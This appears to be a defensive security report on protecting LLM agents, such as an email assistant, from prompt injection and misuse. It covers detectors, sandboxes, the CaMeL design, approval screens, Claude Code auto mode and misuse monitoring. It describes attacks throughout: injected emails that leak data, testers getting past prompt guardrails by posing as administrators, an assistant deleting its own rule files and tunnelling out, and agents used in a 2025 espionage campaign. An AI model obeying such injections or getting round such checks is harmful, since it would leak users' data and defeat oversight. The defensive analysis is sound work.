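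### Screening for injected instructions

A chemical-weapons filter checks for dangerous content, but an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. "Send the figure to this address" is a normal request when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email. A filter for injected instructions therefore needs information about where the text came from.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a proprietary classifier that looks for attacks in the text. TaskTracker, a research tool from Microsoft, looks instead for a change in the model. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, record the model's activations after it has read the user's request, and again after it has also read the email:

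change = activations(request and email) − activations(request alone)

A simple classifier then decides whether the change looks like the effect of new information or of a new task. The researchers trained it on documents with ordinary tasks inserted, such as trivia questions. It still recognised malicious instructions, although its training data contained none. It could also distinguish an instruction to answer a question from a passage that only mentioned it.

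Abdelnabi and colleagues compared the detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Prompt Guard is an open classifier that also detects these attacks.

| Detector | Main test set | Harder private test set |
|---|---|---|
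| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 (0.989 after retraining) |
| Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |

The private set included long documents, several languages, code and synthetic emails. Prompt Shields had been trained on similar data, so TaskTracker's score after retraining is the fairer one to compare.

A detector with an AUC this close to 1 can still miss many attacks. If the scores for attacks and for harmless texts follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.988 would catch about 73% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and one with an AUC of 0.959 would catch about 45%. Real scores may follow other curves, so a buyer should ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate she can accept. Most of the test attacks also came from existing datasets rather than from people trying to beat these detectors.

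TaskTracker detects when the model has recognized an instruction, whether or not the model follows it. This is useful as an early warning, but some of the flagged emails would have done no harm. TaskTracker also needs the model's activations, which the developer of the email assistant cannot get if she uses a closed model through a standard API. In that case, the provider would have to run the probe for her.

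### Adapting a filter to a new attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a filter can adapt after its operators have seen just one example of an attack. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model attempt 1,000 variants of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests. They then retrained an input classifier on the variants and on harmless conversations.

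The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same six kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions, such as the same trick with a different encoding. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12% after retraining on the single examples alone, and about 1.3% after retraining with the variants.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to block the attacks. The rules worked well against familiar attacks but much less well against altered ones. Retraining only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests, though this is partly because the researchers trained and tested on conversations from the same collection.

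The protected models are now old, and the altered attacks still belonged to the six kinds the classifier had learned. The study is evidence that developers can quickly fix a known weakness, but not that the filter would stop a new kind of attack. Someone also has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check will find it after the answer has gone out, and they accept that this is too late when a single answer can cause serious harm.

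Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, automates more of the process. GPT-4o checks every answer before the user receives it and blocks any it classifies as harmful. Another model then writes a new rule for the input filter, which can match a pattern of text or look for requests with a similar meaning. The system started each trial with no rules and wrote about 240. On average, 0.27% of attacks succeeded.

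Most of that protection probably came from GPT-4o. When Slater tried attacks new to the system, the learned rules stopped 68.5% of them and left the rest to the output check. The rules are still useful because they are cheaper to run than a large model and stop many attacks earlier. But a filter that writes its own rules could learn to block harmless users, and an attacker might try to cause this deliberately. Slater's system lets a person switch off any rule, but this helps only if someone reviews the rules.

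### Counting the people a filter blocks by mistake

A filter with a low average false-positive rate can still be almost unusable for one group. The chemical-weapons classifiers of 2025 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points across ordinary traffic, but by 3.4 points on conversations about chemistry. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26% of those in a much harder scientific test. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe also flagged harmless scientific requests, and did so more often than the separate classifiers.

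A low overall false-positive rate can make a high rate for a small group of users easy to miss. If security analysts send 1% of a platform's requests and the filter wrongly blocks 26% of them, the overall rate can still be 0.5% if the rate for everyone else is about 0.24%. The same could happen to doctors who ask about overdoses.

People who write in less common languages face a different risk. The instructions for Anthropic's 2025 input classifier required it to flag attempts to teach the model a new language or cipher, and anything completely unintelligible. This makes sense as a defence against disguised requests, but it could also flag a linguist's questions or messages in a language the classifier handles poorly.

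A filter can be a nuisance even with a low false-positive rate. If errors are independent, someone who sends 20 requests on each of 22 working days has an 89% chance of at least one wrongful block that month at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and a 20% chance at 0.05%. If errors cluster on certain subjects, the same few people will experience most of them.

The team should therefore collect harmless requests from each group and report each group's false-positive rate beside the detection rate. It should also set a limit on each group's false-positive rate before choosing the threshold. Some filters will far exceed these limits. In Slater's test, the open classifier Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of attacks but also flagged 224 of 520 harmless prompts. Slater's system, which ran after Llama Guard 4, stopped the remaining attacks, but it could only block more requests, so the harmless prompts already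 flagged stayed blocked.

### Platform filters and application filters

The platform is the right place to enforce rules that hardly any customer has a legitimate reason to break, such as those against making chemical weapons. It can spread the cost of a good classifier across many products, and if it hosts the model, the classifier can use the model's activations. It can also connect suspicious requests from one account across many sessions, which a filter that reads only one exchange cannot do.

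The application developer knows much more than the platform about what users need. A hospital's assistant should discuss lethal doses, and a security company's assistant should be able to read malicious code. The platform can therefore let customers adjust some thresholds while keeping a fixed minimum for the most serious harms.

To help the filter catch injection, the application also has to show it which text came from the user and which came from outside. If the email assistant pastes the request and the inbox into one block of text, even a good platform filter may be unable to tell the user's instruction from the attacker's.

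The developer also decides what happens when the classifier flags an email. Discarding every flagged email would protect the budget figure, but the assistant would then fail at much of its work, as agents protected by PromptGuard did in the tests by He and colleagues. She could instead leave the email out of the summary, tell the user why, and let the user open it directly. A security analyst whose job involves receiving hostile emails needs a different arrangement, such as a mode that summarises flagged emails but has no access to the sending tool.

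## Limiting what a manipulated application can do

Some hostile emails will get past the filter, and the model will obey some of those. The email assistant's developer therefore has to decide how much harm the assistant could do while following a stranger's instructions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary security controls rarely achieve that, but they can remove much of what an attacker would use.

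### Permissions, sandboxes and network limits

NVIDIA's AI red team spent six months testing agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes four flaws the team kept finding: too many people could use the agent, its tools could run arbitrary code, it could connect to any network address, and it could read passwords and keys in plain text.

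Poor access control was the most common weakness the testers found. Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone on the company's internal network. The testers misused those credentials through the agents and often copied them for use elsewhere. Agents that answered only a short list of people were much harder to attack.

An access list does not stop an email containing injected instructions, because the sender never logs in. The harm depends on whose permissions the agent holds. If an email assistant runs under an account that can read every mailbox in the company, one hostile email can expose them all. If it has only the permissions of the person using it, as NVIDIA recommends, the attacker can reach only that user's mailbox. Microsoft also gives each agent its own verifiable identity, so administrators can control what it may use and revoke its access.

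Developers can also limit which tools an application has. An assistant that only summarises email doesn't need to send any. General-purpose tools are the most dangerous, and NVIDIA ranks arbitrary code execution as the greatest risk in an agent that others can reach. Developers often give an agent a tool that runs any command because it saves building a separate tool for each task. A list of permitted commands offers limited protection, because a coding agent has to run tests and install packages, and an attacker who controls the tests or the package can use either command to run code. The ability to write files can also let an attacker run code if another program later runs what the agent wrote.

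NVIDIA advises developers to avoid command tools where possible. If an agent needs them, it should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and few outside connections, and be able to write only to a folder from which nothing runs.

A sandbox with open internet access can still leak data, so NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to a short list of destinations. Where a company had done this, the testers had to work through the agent itself, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They could still get credentials by getting the agent to display them in the chat. Network limits protect the email assistant even less, since the mail server has to be on the list and data can leak through it.

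Secrets therefore need their own control. The agent should never hold a lasting password or key. A separate program can store the mail password and connect to the server, so the model has no password to reveal. If a task does need a credential, NVIDIA recommends one that grants little access, expires soon and stops working when the task ends.

NVIDIA's list of flaws is a good checklist, but NVIDIA does not give the share of agents with each one.

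### Guardrails that are only instructions

The most common protection NVIDIA's testers found was a system prompt with instructions to avoid dangerous actions, sometimes backed by a second model that judged the first one's behaviour. The testers regularly got past both by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave them remote control of the machine it ran on.

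A law firm reports a worse case on Mondaq, a site for legal and business articles. Through a consumer assistant's ordinary chat window, the firm's testers gained full administrative control of the server environment behind it. The assistant's safety rules were in text files that it had permission to edit, and the testers deleted them. When a restriction blocked the assistant's connection to the outside, it tried one tunnelling service after another until one worked, because it had been instructed to be resourceful.

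The testers then had the assistant write a plan for attacking its own environment, which they did not carry out, and an email with a hidden prompt injection aimed at another user's agent. The case is weak evidence about consumer agents in general, because it covers one product and comes from a firm that sells such assessments. But any developer can check for the same flaw by testing whether the agent's account can write to the file that holds its rules.

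Even rules that the agent cannot edit may work unpredictably. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that adding example conversations raised the rate of safe replies by up to 4.5% when the prompt told the model it was a safe assistant, but lowered it by up to 21.2% when the prompt told the model to produce safe answers. They tested jailbreaks, so the numbers do not carry over to injected emails, but a developer who adds a few helpful examples to a system prompt should rerun her tests.

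Spotlighting is a text-based defense against injections. The application encodes untrusted text or marks it, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model to treat anything in that form as information only. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside its classifiers. It requires few resources and no retraining.

A defence written into the prompt also depends on the model following it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded against spotlighting more than 95% of the time. Google's warning in the prompt did far better in its calendar test, so such text can help a lot against a particular attacker, but it should not be the only safeguard stopping a stranger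 from using the sending tool.

Narisetty and colleagues compare the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers largely solved it by fixing the structure of each database query before adding the user's text, rather than by getting better at recognising hostile input. This works because database commands have a formal grammar. No such grammar separates instructions from data in the English text a language model receives, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

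### What a year of attacks added to Microsoft's list

Microsoft's red team published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025, based largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes a second version, which draws on 12 months of attacks on deployed agents and adds seven categories:

- Supply chain compromise: a plugin or tool from another company contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
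- Goal hijacking: the attacker redirects the agent's aim while it still appears to be doing the user's task.
- Trust escalation between agents: a compromised agent claims a false identity or more authority than it has, and another agent believes it.
- Visual attacks: an agent that operates a screen follows instructions in images or in text too small for people to read.
- Session contamination: material planted early in a long session biases later decisions, although no single step looks wrong.
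- Plugin and protocol abuse: the attacker exploits the standards that connect agents to tools, for instance by hiding instructions in a tool's description.
- Disclosure of capabilities: the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules that decide when it asks for approval.

The last category is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's bug bar, which does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the testers first had to learn how the agent worked, and often they could do so just by asking. A leaked prompt may do no direct harm, but an agent's prompt leaking deserves more attention than it gets under the bug bar.

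The email assistant's developer should also treat tool descriptions as part of her program. If she connects a calendar tool from another company, a later edit to its description could change what the assistant does, even if the code stays the same. Microsoft recommends locking every outside tool to a specific version and watching for changes.

Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure, and did so "at very high frequency". In several engagements, they achieved serious results, such as stealing data, without any human action after the agent had started. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way to start an attack, and a single successful injection could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where they affected later sessions.

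### Separating instructions from data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that limit what untrusted text can influence. Each gives up some of an agent's flexibility.

| Design | How it works | What a hostile document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, which never reads it |
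| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of a message |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Produce a wrong answer about itself |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Distort the text that the reading model produces |
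| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task before any outside text arrives | Distort the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | As much as before, since this design guards against hostile text in the request |

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines the dual model with a written program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that adds checks on the program before it runs, explains the original design, which works as follows:

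1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, such as a date, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
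5. Before each tool call, a rule in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The labels matter because a fixed program can still send the wrong data. If the user asks the assistant to email a report to a client, an attacker who cannot add a step may still get the budget figure into the report. A rule can block that email if the figure's label does not list the client as a reader.

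Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, against 84% for an agent without it, and that no injection of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens. These are modest drawbacks for such strong protection, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design because only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works, according to *AgentDyn* (2026). The AgentDyn benchmark has more such tasks, and *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of them with any model. CaMeL's attack success rate there was also zero, but that is weak evidence of protection when the agent completes no tasks. Part of the reason for these failures may be that someone has to write extensive rules for each new set of tools.

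CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second wrote a summary, and a third sent it to a colleague. CaMeL protected each agent, but the summary contained an injected instruction from the database. The third agent received the summary as part of its request, which it trusted, so it sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

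The remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately and have the interpreter refuse any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded on an average of 12.9% of attacked tasks without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with the new method. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added protection, so the results show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how much current models gain from it.

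CaMeL reduced task completion more on a separate benchmark of industrial tasks than in the original test. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Separating instructions from data between agents lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively.

Agents that operate a screen are harder still to constrain, because the planning model has to write its program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model plan for many possible situations in advance. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add new steps but could steer the agent between existing ones.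 For example, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to take the branch for closing cookie notices, and its click would open a malicious site.

These security figures come mainly from fixed sets of attacks, as did spotlighting's good reputation. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a simpler system that checks each tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% of attacked tasks, and the adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. The agent also completed fewer of its users' tasks, 27.1% instead of 45.2%. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind, their paper has not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that their attack may have been weak. A rule in ordinary code could plausibly be harder to beat than a detector, but nobody has yet tested that with a strong attacker.

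### One email, with and without the controls

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains instructions to find the budget figure and send it to a stranger.

In the least protected version, the assistant runs under an account with access to every mailbox. It reads the hostile email, searches the finance director's messages for the figure and sends it, while the user sees an ordinary summary. It could also delete the evidence if it has a tool for that.

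An assistant with only her permissions cannot open the finance director's mailbox, but the attack still works if a colleague has sent her the figure. The network limit does not block the message, because it goes to the approved mail server. If the assistant has no sending tool, or the tool accepts only known contacts, it cannot send the figure to the stranger. If there is an approval screen, the outcome depends on whether she reads what it shows.

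With a fixed plan, the assistant decides before opening any email that it will read the inbox, summarise it and show the result. The plan does not include searching for the budget figure or calling the sending tool, so the hostile email cannot cause either, even if it fully manipulates the model that reads it. The email can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by adding a false report that a supplier has changed its bank details. CaMeL does not try to prevent this, and the user may act on the false report herself.

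Other requests give the attacker more influence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan must then include a search and a reply, and the attacker's email influences both. The assistant might add confidential details, such as the budget figure, to the reply, even in characters that the screen does not display. CaMeL's labels would show that the figure came from a message the attacker was not allowed to read, and a rule could block the reply or leave the decision to the user.

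Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that an email assistant rarely needs to choose its actions based on incoming messages, so following a fixed plan should make it only slightly less useful. That is probably true for summaries and simple replies, but less so when a user tells it to "do what my manager asks in this email", because the steps are then in the untrusted text.

### Approval by habit

Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, can treat a user's original request as approval to send a message. This avoids an unnecessary confirmation when the user has written the message and named the recipient. It is riskier when the request is "reply with the information he needs", because the user has approved a message without seeing its contents.

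Users who are asked to approve every action may approve dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

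If the email assistant's users were as inattentive as the testers, the approval screen would reduce successful leaks from 22% of attempts to about 19%. Users might do better, because a strange address is easier to notice than a dangerous command and the testers were not risking their own projects. Even so, the screen provides much less protection than it appears to in a demonstration.

Microsoft's red team recommends that the product split a combined action into its parts before asking for approval, and that it build the description from the actual tool call, since a manipulated agent can describe its own action misleadingly. It also recommends that ordinary code decide when to ask, because a model can be persuaded not to, and that actions that are hard to reverse need stronger approval than those that are easy to undo.

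### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's questions with a classifier. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets an agent read files and edit the user's project without a check. A fast filter screens all other actions, and a slower check reviews any that the filter flags. Both see the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read, so hostile text in a document or a persuasive explanation from the agent can't influence them directly. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

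| Test | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check makes the product usable but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

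In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, separately attacked the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts by an outside tester succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Auto mode explains little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without it. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model. The test is more informative about OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, which cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

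Outside results are less reassuring. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it beats auto mode 80% of the time. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test of ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. Some of those actions never reached the classifier, but it still missed 70% among the kinds of action it is meant to review. The summary is second-hand and the test used an earlier version, but unclear requests are common in ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

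The email assistant's developer can make both kinds of check easier by asking less often. If the recipient and the text of a message both come from the user's request, such as "tell Priya I'm away on Tuesday", the assistant can send it without asking. If either comes from an incoming email, the approval screen appears and marks the parts that came from someone else. The same rule should apply to messages sent to colleagues, since an attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a payment. If the user asked only for a summary, the plan has no step that sends anything, so there is nothing to approve.

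## Detecting attacks and misuse in live use

The email assistant now has an approval screen and a filter for incoming messages, and it will have a better-trained model once the provider releases it. Each of these deals with one message or action at a time. Monitoring means recording what the product does after release and looking for patterns across many messages, users and days.

### What a check on one request misses

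Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of harmless requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators asked for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity prices. Many Americans hold that opinion and could ask for the same things, so a filter that checks only one request for a comic strip lacks the information to distinguish them from the operators. The operators, however, wrote their prompts in Chinese, asked for comments in the voice of Americans, and hid their location. They also asked for code to automate logging in to several social networks, and uploaded a work report on setting up accounts that would evade detection.

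Repeated probing is also hard to detect when each request is checked separately. A filter that blocks 39 of 40 versions of a jailbreak has a good record, but the attacker still succeeds with the one it missed. The 39 blocked requests were warning signs of the attack. Google (2026) reports frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models. Extraction usually involves sending a model many questions, each of which may be ordinary, and training a copy on the answers.

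With agents, the order of actions matters. The email assistant is supposed to read emails, search the mailbox and send messages. If it does all three when the user asked only for a summary, something has probably gone wrong.

Weak signals become much more useful when a platform adds them up. Suppose a classifier flags 40% of scammers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. It would work poorly as a filter for single requests. But if the platform checks 20 requests from each account and raises an alert at five or more flags, it catches about 95% of scammers' accounts and wrongly flags about 0.26% of the others. That is still about 2,600 of every million legitimate accounts, so the base-rate problem applies to accounts as well as requests. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold for some users. A translator of romance novels, for example, might trigger the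 classifier every day.

A scammer can defeat this rule by spreading 20 requests over ten accounts, so that no account reaches five marks. The platform therefore has to work out which accounts have the same operator. OpenAI (2025) linked several accounts used for developing malware to one Russian-speaking operator who worked through proxies, which hide where a connection comes from. In another case, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) notes that the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing emails.

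### The case for monitoring the whole application

Testing before release covers one version of the product, for a limited time, against attacks the testers thought of. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that developers should treat successful attacks as a normal part of operation and prepare for them.

Their argument starts from the observation that all substantial software has defects. Language models make this worse because the same input can produce different behaviour, so engineers cannot prove that a model is safe in the way they sometimes can for ordinary code. Testing and filters reduce the number of successful attacks, but some will still succeed, and someone has to detect them.

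Zhang and colleagues base their approach on endpoint detection and response, in which a security team continuously monitors an organisation's computers and follows set procedures when something fails. Ordinary software often fails with a recognisable symptom, such as a crash. A manipulated assistant may instead produce a fluent, plausible summary, so its operators need to look for less obvious signs.

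This is a convincing case for monitoring. Zhang and colleagues go further and call the lack of monitoring the main barrier to trustworthy deployment, ahead of any shortage of model capability. That claim is harder to accept, because better models have greatly reduced the number of successful injections in some tests, leaving fewer to detect.

The paper by Zhang and colleagues is also a position paper. It proposes signals to watch for but does not measure how many attacks they would catch or how many false alarms they would cause. Some of the signals look weak. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking retrieved text for imperative language, but office emails are full of instructions. They also suggest tracking the model's internal states over a conversation, which the developer of the email assistant cannot do with a closed model.

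### What to log

Zhang and colleagues sort threats into 14 categories and match each with the records that could reveal it. The table applies some of their suggestions to the email assistant. The last row is this report's addition.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The source of each email or document the model read, with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) | Where an injected instruction came from, and whether someone altered a document later |
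| Every tool call, in order, with its details and the request that led to it | A hijacked task, or a loop that keeps calling expensive tools |
| Every change to long-term memory, and the later replies that used it | Instructions planted in one session that take effect in another |
| A safety score for each turn of a conversation | A jailbreak that proceeds in small steps |
| Changes to the model, standing instructions and permissions | A setting that someone weakened, or a new version that behaves differently |
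| What the approval screen displayed and what the user chose | Dangerous actions that users approve out of habit |

Microsoft says its tools for agents record an agent's actions and each time a rule is applied, so that an administrator can step in when something looks wrong. Records of blocked actions are worth keeping because they show what an attacker was trying to do.

Logs can have gaps. In 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual record in the customer's audit log if the user asked it not to link to the file. Before Microsoft fixed the fault, an employee could have read confidential documents through Copilot, and an investigator relying on the log would have missed it.

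A developer can look for gaps in the logs during red teaming. After each successful attack, a colleague who did not take part tries to reconstruct it from the log alone. If the colleague cannot tell which email started the attack or what left the mailbox, the log needs another field.

### Turning a finding into a detection rule

The simplest rule for detecting the attack that leaked the budget figure would match the hostile email's wording or sender, but it would stop working once the attacker changed them.

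Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rebuilt the malware and tested it again until nothing detected it. Attackers used to need days of work to get around a new detection signature, but this group could do it with little effort. Attackers could evade a filter that matches the wording of emails in the same way.

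A rule based on behaviour should last longer, because the attacker can change every word of the email but still has to get the figure out. For the email assistant, the rule could raise an alert when three things happen in one task:

1. The user's request does not ask the assistant to send anything.
2. The assistant reads at least one message from outside the company.
3. It then tries to call the sending tool.

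The third condition covers attempts to send messages as well as messages that are sent. If the assistant follows a fixed plan with no sending step, any attempt to send is suspicious, whatever the email contains.

The tester can try the rule on records she already has. The figure left the mailbox 11 times in the original 50 attack runs, so the rule should raise at least 11 alerts on them. She then runs it on a month of ordinary use to see how many false alarms it would cause each week. If it would cause 300 a week and the company has one part-time reviewer, she needs to narrow the rule before switching it on.

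Findings from real misuse can lead to rules in the same way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic then extended its classifiers and probes to cover methods common among the most dangerous accounts. ATT&CK has no entries for some of the most worrying behaviour, such as an AI agent carrying out many stages of an attack on its own, so Anthropic is developing separate signals for it.

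### Which alerts come first

Security teams often calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact. If any of them is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues use a sum instead:

score = threat posed by the actor + help given by the model + actual or possible impact

The score is the sum of three parts and runs from 0 to 100. Suppose someone has used Claude to build working malware but there is no sign of a victim yet. Multiplying the parts would put the case at the bottom of the queue because its impact is zero, although this is the best time to stop it. Adding them lets the other two parts move the case up the queue.

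The number of hacking methods an account used was only weakly related to its score (a correlation of 0.27), so counting methods would be a poor substitute for the score. The kind of activity was a better guide. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move from one computer to others inside a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This is only modest support for the ranking, because Anthropic designed the score and calculated it from the same activity. A high score means that a case deserves attention, but it does not measure how much damage someone did.

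Some attacks move too fast for a daily review of alerts to stop them. Anthropic describes a break-in that went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The most serious alerts should therefore trigger an automatic action that is easy to undo, such as suspending a tool, and a person should review that action soon afterwards.

For the email assistant, the most urgent case is a message that has already left the mailbox. An attempt that the approval screen stopped comes next, and a suspicious email that the assistant ignored can wait. The order should change if the same suspicious email arrives in 200 mailboxes.

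### Reviewing a case and acting on it

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out six steps for responding to misuse of Claude: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Cases come from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators work out what an account was doing and, where the evidence allows, who was behind it. The company then bans the accounts involved, uses the findings to improve its safeguards and shares information that others could use.

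Attribution is often uncertain. In its June report, OpenAI linked a second group of ChatGPT accounts to a wider network on X, whose accounts reposted each other and quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. It could not establish which institution the operators worked for. It also found images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, but said this was not enough to connect the two. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since one campaign criticised the building of data centres and the wider network spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It published screenshots of the posts, so outsiders can check part of its reasoning.

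A platform can act against misuse without knowing who a user works for. A warning may be enough for a first, ambiguous request. Restrictions suit work that can be either harmful or useful. For example, Anthropic sends some security requests through a programme that verifies defenders and then lets them continue. Bans are for clear misuse, but some banned users return. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a new ban on a Russian influence operation that the company had already reported on a year earlier.

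Sometimes the account holder is the victim. Anthropic found that criminals had stolen a company's API key, the credential its software used to reach an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases the platform should revoke the key and tell its owner, because banning the customer would punish the wrong party. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes a trade in such access through underground proxy services. When several buyers share one stolen key, the platform may see an unlikely mixture of work on a single account, which can help it detect the theft.

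A person who misuses a product may also be a victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance and investment scams. Some users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts. OpenAI banned the accounts, took steps to make it harder for the operators to return, and shared information with the authorities. In a case like this, sharing information may matter more than the ban.

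Banning an account quickly alerts its operators that they have been found, and investigators may then be unable to find their other accounts, but waiting lets the harm continue. When an attack is under way against identifiable people, the platform should stop it first, even if the investigation is less complete as a result.

### The 2025 espionage case

The best-known case of this kind is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and built software around it so it could carry out an attack with little human direction. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Code finding targets, breaking in, moving through networks, collecting data and deciding what to do next.

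Anthropic discovered the campaign through suspicious activity on its own service. Monitoring limited the damage, but the attackers broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic stopped them.

The attackers in the campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, largely because of how they had combined hacking methods. Counting the methods would not have singled them out, because they used 30, against a median of 16, and several low-risk accounts used more. A monitor that judged each command separately could have missed the combination, since a security tester might run the same commands with permission.

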